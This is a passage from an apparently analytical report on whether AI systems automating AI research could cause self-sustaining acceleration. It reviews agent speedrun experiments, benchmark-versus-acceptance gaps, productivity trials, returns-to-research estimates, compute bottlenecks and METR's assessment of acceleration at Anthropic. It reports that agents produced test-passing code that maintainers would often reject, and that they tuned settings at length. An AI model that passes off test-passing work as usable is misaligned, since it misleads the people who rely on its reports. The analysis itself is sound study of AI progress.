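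The contest shows that agents can help improve training code that people have already worked on for a long time. Its history contains only successes, so it cannot show how often agents fail. The history also does not record how much the human partners directed the agents or what the attempts cost. The tricks found in the contest may not work on larger models.

### Agents with a research budget

METR (2026) filled in some of these gaps in July by running six agents on the speedrun without human help. Each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 on chips and model use over five days. For comparison, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement.

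METR then calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

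These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. In either case, the agents' gains equaled only one or two typical human contributions.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 studied the timings in its own logs and found a good way to load data faster. But it also tried about 650 variants of its solution, mostly small changes to a few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for improving other models.

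METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples faster than a person but can't reach the high ones, so running it again doesn't help much. In two earlier benchmarks, agents also did better than people on small time budgets and worse on large ones. RE-Bench (2024) gives people and agents the same machine-learning problems and the same chips, and PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research. A test that stops after a few hours can therefore make agents look much better at research than they are.

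The newest models keep making progress for longer. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). The agents had eight chips each and no internet access. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
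|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82 percent | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54 percent | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52 percent | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36 percent | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8 percent | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 had closed 41 percent of the gap after its first day and closed as much again in the following week. The ranking is rough because Prime Intellect continued only each model's most promising run, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours.

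Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones ran their experiments better. Training results vary by chance, and weaker models would reject an idea after one bad run. They also mistook their own programming errors for proof that an idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the training setup. These research skills go well beyond writing code.

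But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Its agents started far behind the human record and could close most of the gap with techniques like those already in the research literature. METR's agents started close to the record and had to go beyond it, which helps explain why their gains were much smaller. Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology, in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans had made in five months.

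Agents can sometimes beat a human record by running a very large number of experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus cut the number of steps to 2,930 from the human baseline of 2,990, a 2 percent improvement. However, developers could not afford to repeat full-sized training runs so often.

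### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR studied how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source software projects. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

If an agent passes the tests on 80 problems out of 100, only about 40 of its solutions are ready to use. Test scores therefore exaggerate how much an agent can do without anyone checking its work. The agent might still be able to fix the other 40. METR notes that better instructions or human feedback might make the agents more useful, and human programmers also revise their work after a review. In AI research, the same shortfall could build up if each experiment reuses code from earlier ones.

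### Trials with working programmers

METR has also run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers doing their ordinary work. In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

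The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Bowley notes in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) that they believed AI had sped them up. The result is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new recruits took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

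METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many developers didn't want to work without AI, and this skewed the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the others. AI would save her a quarter of her time. If she leaves out the five tasks it helps with, the trial will find no saving.

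Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR is changing the design and considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose.

Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on self-reports, which are unreliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents' median estimates were that AI made them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

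Trials and surveys of this kind test Premise 3 only indirectly, because they measure people working with AI, not AI working alone. They also measure programming, and a laboratory whose programmers work twice as fast does not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast. METR looked for a wider effect on the pace of research inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

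### Choosing what to work on

Nearly all these tests give the AI system a goal and a way of measuring success, both of which a researcher leading a project usually has to find. METR's November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, as METR itself does, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

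The first result is striking because the same generation of models can finish a week's worth of well-specified engineering. It comes from one kind of design task and one organisation's staff, so it can't show how far behind humans the models are at judgement in general. But it fits the lack of new methods in Prime Intellect's runs and Anthropic's report that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

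The evidence therefore supports premise 3 well for improving code and training recipes when a computer can score the result. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can choose research directions as well as good researchers. This ability is also hard to train by reinforcement learning, because it may take months or years to find out whether a direction was good.

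## Estimates of whether research gains outrun rising difficulty

Premise 5 depends largely on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Economists first compared the two for human researchers in ordinary industries.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a thousand researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes two thousand to do the same, research productivity has halved. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, so money spent on laboratory equipment is counted as extra researchers.

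Since 1971 the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. In the 2017 working-paper version, the source of these figures, the increase ranges from 8-fold on a narrow definition of chip research to about 350-fold when only spending by Intel and AMD is counted.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
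|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 percent | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2 to −9.9 percent | 7 to 11 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 percent | 20 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 percent | 13 |

There are exceptions to the decline in research productivity. It rose in cotton on one measure, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. A more general objection is that research may yield less in old fields while new ones open. Bloom and colleagues answer it with figures for the whole economy, which include the new fields. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but the economy's productivity grows no faster than it did then.

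These results are strong evidence against an explosion if research effort is fixed. In the model that Bloom and colleagues fit to the chip data, research productivity falls by about 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in transistor density. If companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold. Its growth would have slowed from 35 percent a year to less than 9 percent.

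### When research produces researchers

Chip companies had to hire their extra researchers. If a technology can do research itself, every improvement adds to the research effort, which changes what the same data imply. Transistor density grew by 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so density doubled five times for each doubling of effort. This ratio, called the returns to research, is only about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole.

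Thorstad's chip evidence against an explosion is therefore weaker than it looks. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded their research so quickly, and the returns were still high. Chip progress did not explode, because chips could not design their successors and people had to build the factories.

Software can improve without new factories. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Suppose AI does all the research and efficiency has just doubled. The workforce is now twice as large, but the next doubling takes more work than the last one. With returns of *r*, it takes 2 to the power 1/*r* times as much.

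| Returns to research | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Workforce, compared with before | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 0.7 times |

When the value is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, so 1 is again the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the special case where AI has completely replaced human researchers.

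### Estimates from chess, vision and language

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the returns to software research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. They concluded that software probably improves faster, which would put the returns above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had estimated a lower figure in 2024 from the history of computer chess. Davidson and Houlden later made estimates for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill for vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates and adds another.

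| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

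Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Tadepalli's calculation shows how little data the estimates rest on. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The returns are the ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. But the plausible range for efficiency growth is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so the returns could be anywhere from about 0.5, which implies that progress would slow down, to about 2.3, which implies that it would accelerate rapidly.

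The denominator is also poorly measured, because staff numbers include people who do no research and leave out the chips on which researchers run experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If total research effort, including chips, grew threefold a year, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give returns of 0.84, which is below the threshold instead of above it.

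Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply after full automation. If the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The assumption that "nothing else got in the way" is a large one at the lower end of that range. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes only 11 percent less time than the last. In the simple model above, the pace becomes ten times faster only after 20 doublings, when efficiency has risen a millionfold. With returns of 1.9, this takes seven doublings, a rise of about 130-fold. Nobody knows whether software efficiency can still improve a millionfold, and if it can't, returns just above 1 would do little to speed up progress.

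### When people still do part of the research

All these estimates are for a world in which AI does all the research. Tadepalli objects that they also treat quality and quantity as interchangeable. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the work each chip does on those tasks) have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

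Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, far above the required 1. Returns for efficiency are much closer to that threshold, at 1.07. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them.

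Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published disagreements. The capability estimate is also generous, because it assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, even though the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. It also treats METR's tidy tasks as representative of real research. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but one happened in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest. Knowing that growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty.

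### Whether researchers can replace chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A growing number of AI researchers might cope with a fixed stock of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, or by running small experiments and using the results to predict what would happen in large ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. This is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, and AI researchers can keep raising output on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the stock of chips limits output,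 however many researchers there are.

With such a ceiling, a software explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the technology advanced, and so quickly that a fixed team of people could also cause one. Bloom and colleagues' data make this unlikely.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing was 2.58, which would mean that companies can easily replace one with the other.

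But AI models were also growing. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the cost of one experiment was rising faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they could not do without those experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

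The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers. There are reasons to distrust both:

- Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.
- This assumption fixes the number of large experiments that a company can afford, so the data cannot show what companies do when that number changes. The second estimate suffers most.
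- Much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.
- The first estimate is less stable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the company's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 percent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

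A company could settle the question by randomly assigning some teams more staff and others more chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive and suggest cheaper alternatives, such as giving teams extra AI labour instead of extra people, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get around the bottleneck, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. This is true for experiments on a model of fixed quality. But if developers use each efficiency gain to build a better model with the same chips, an experiment near the size of the newest model takes as much compute as before. Their argument therefore works only if small experiments are informative about large models.

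Training also takes time, and the longest runs last three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its main training instead of training a new one. They found no direct evidence on how much a model could improve this way.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Computing power for training may matter even more than computing power for experiments. By a widely used estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same quality.

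At this small scale, all the inventions they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Including rough figures from other research for those they could not test still left the total below a hundredfold, far short of 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by changing the scale. Before 2017 the leading design for language models was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The transformer, on which today's models are based, then replaced it. The transformer helps more when developers have more computing power. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a low standard of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

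Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of 2023 models and estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplied that by 3.7, and smaller inventions brought the total to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both give much larger gains to developers with more computing power.

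Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be an old idea, the transformer, yielding larger gains as models grow. If developers invented nothing new but trained ever larger transformers, their algorithms would seem to get 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would not improve at all when compared with an earlier transformer.

This is a serious problem for the estimates of returns to research, which come from years when computing power was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues, using evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, report that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, the first rate gives returns of 1.07 and the second gives 0.47. The lower figure may be the better guide to a software explosion, which would have to happen on a fixed stock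 of chips.

It may also be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers found algorithms suited to large computers because their employers kept buying larger computers, and that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do. This is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what they would find, and the evidence so far comes from researchers who had no need to look for such algorithms.

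Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method that helps only at large scale is hard to discover, because it looks unimpressive in small experiments. Their own work partly answers this concern, since the transformer's advantage visibly grew with model size even though none of their models had more than 29 million weights, which is tiny. But they knew in advance which design to test, whereas AI researchers would need to pick out the next transformer from thousands of ideas that look equally good at small scale. Extending the trend to 2023 also took a very long extrapolation.

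### Fifteen percent for each point

The estimates so far describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that applies now, while people and AI do research together. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

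Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The first is the familiar ratio. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives returns of exactly 1. The third comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The condition becomes

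1 × rise in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

so the rise has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Put another way, one more point on the index costs about 15 percent more research effort than the last one. If the better model repays that by making research at least 15 percent more productive, progress can speed up without more staff or chips.

To estimate the actual rise, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model did not speed up research at all. For the newer model, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that a Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

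Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also concerns only people's own work, which is just one of the inputs to research. If the true gain was twofold, the rise was about 4 percent per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first ten points, then reached four times its starting level over the last six. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but each of the last six would have added 16 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

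The effect of a point on research has the least evidence of any input. But the conclusion depends at least as much on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, because that rate sets the threshold. The paper lists several published estimates of the rate, which give very different results when put into its formula.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Rise needed per index point |
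|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | Initial training, the figure they use | 1 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, the threshold is 7 percent, so a rise of 9 percent would exceed it. With the lowest estimate, self-sustaining acceleration is a long way off. Tadepalli reached the same diagnosis using a different model, so better measurements of algorithmic efficiency would be more useful than further refinement of either theory. AI companies have most of the data needed for these measurements.

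### Five hundred times faster

Progress could become much faster without crossing any of these thresholds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of intellectual work AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. This has little effect on total research effort now, because AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI's share rivals that of people, the total will grow at roughly the same rate as AI's contribution.

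Suppose AI's contribution starts at a thousandth of the human contribution and grows 26-fold a year. It would still be under 3 percent of the human contribution after one year, about two-thirds of it after two, and more than 17 times as large after three.

The figure of 500 compares annual percentage growth rates. If human effort grows at 5 percent a year, 500 times that is 2,500 percent, which is the 26-fold growth in the example. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. Human effort would double every 14 years and AI effort every 11 weeks, so AI effort would double about 67 times as often. Both comparisons are correct, but doubling times are a better guide to how much faster progress could be, because research effort compounds.

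MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the AI growth rate from three trends: the best models get more capable, models of a given ability get cheaper to run, and companies buy more chips to run them on. For the first trend, they multiply a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training computation by a threefold gain from better algorithms and another threefold gain from improvements after the initial training. The product is about 40-fold, which they round down to more than 30-fold. The figure for improvements after the initial training is an informal estimate from Anthropic. The figure for training computation is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for 2022 to 2024.

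A model trained with 40 times as much effective computation is better, but it cannot be counted as 40 workers. Adding up AI labour requires a number for how many copies of a weaker model are worth one copy of a stronger one, and Tadepalli's example of the first-year students shows why there may be no such number. The figure of 500 is therefore only rough.

The argument would still hold, however, if AI research effort doubled far less often than every 11 weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In Bloom and colleagues' model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of research effort, which has averaged 4.3 percent a year in the United States since the 1930s. Progress ten times as fast would therefore require effort to grow about ten times as fast, doubling every 19 months.

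This route needs more chips, because two of the trends include them. It also assumes that research effort is what limits progress, but MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development.

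## What has been measured inside AI companies

The least certain number in the estimates of self-sustaining acceleration is how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research. Only the companies that build the models can observe this directly. In 2026 Anthropic published figures about its own work and then let METR examine its internal records.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, meaning added to its shared programs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

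More code does not mean proportionately more research. An AI system may write 200 lines where a person would write 100, and some of its code may hardly matter. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers keep their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but that does not mean software was improving 14 times as fast. Anthropic says its own eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

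Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But the fixes were probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's salary, since it had not paid anyone to make them.

Code review has become a bottleneck because Anthropic's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, so people still need to look for bugs themselves.

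Anthropic's staff survey is more relevant. The median researcher reported a fourfold gain in output, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings, without tiring. The article calls this very unlikely. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

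### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the code figure is still informative, although some colleagues there disagree. Suppose that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing. In the simplest standard model, a 1 percent increase in code always raises output by the same percentage, which equals the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding,

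gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding)

With eight times the code and half of researchers' time spent coding, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tried other assumptions, and the answer hardly changed.

| How well code can replace other work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in output |
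|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 times |
| Well (elasticity of 3) | 4.2 times | 95 percent | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time coding and more on the work that is holding them up. They could then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount.

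The answer depends far more on what share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half because most people he asked found that reasonable. The gain is exactly 2 if the true share was a third, and about 1.7 if it was a quarter.

Wordy code would also lower the estimate. In METR's first trial with programmers, those who used AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, the real increase at Anthropic is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, and gets a gain of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may write code that adds little because writing it has become fun. On the other hand, the model leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but the evidence supports no more than "around 2".

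A researcher who gets twice as much done must still wait for chips to run experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: if researchers get x times as much done, the company's research goes x^0.55 times as fast. By this rule, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research only 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double its speed.

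### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

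The conclusion is uncertain. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team agreed with it. METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
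|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost two years of progress at the old pace. The 95 percent interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty produce the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in pace, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

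METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone are also consistent with a single large jump, Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the usual speed before and after it. The newer internal models are too good for this to be likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

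*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, had suggested that Anthropic might have trained that model with an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress would later slow again. Outsiders could not test this explanation, but METR had access to the training records and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

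### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI would then be making progress about two-thirds faster, not twice as fast.

The 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas.

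In that example, people still choose the ideas. METR found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life". For now, Claude contributes to better versions of itself mostly by helping the researchers at Anthropic who build them.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for Premise 5, but a year is a short time, and the finding doesn't rule out a gradual rise in difficulty, which would slow progress without any one input running out.

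### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Economists most need this information to work out whether research gains outpace rising difficulty, so readers can learn much less about Premise 5 from the assessment than METR's staff presumably know.

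Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine.

METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, though it used Claude free of charge, mostly to analyse data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Neither event undermines the main estimate, but readers have to take a good deal on trust.

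The news agency AP (2026) reported that the pace at which Anthropic was developing its AI systems had roughly doubled in a year. METR's figure covers only tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. The best models also already score near the maximum on the benchmarks, which may therefore miss some of their improvement.

### The early warning threshold

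Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company at this threshold must be making progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. AI's work on AI research must also plausibly be the cause.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains. The private version of the report put the acceleration closer to a doubling. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and Anthropic had written that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible".

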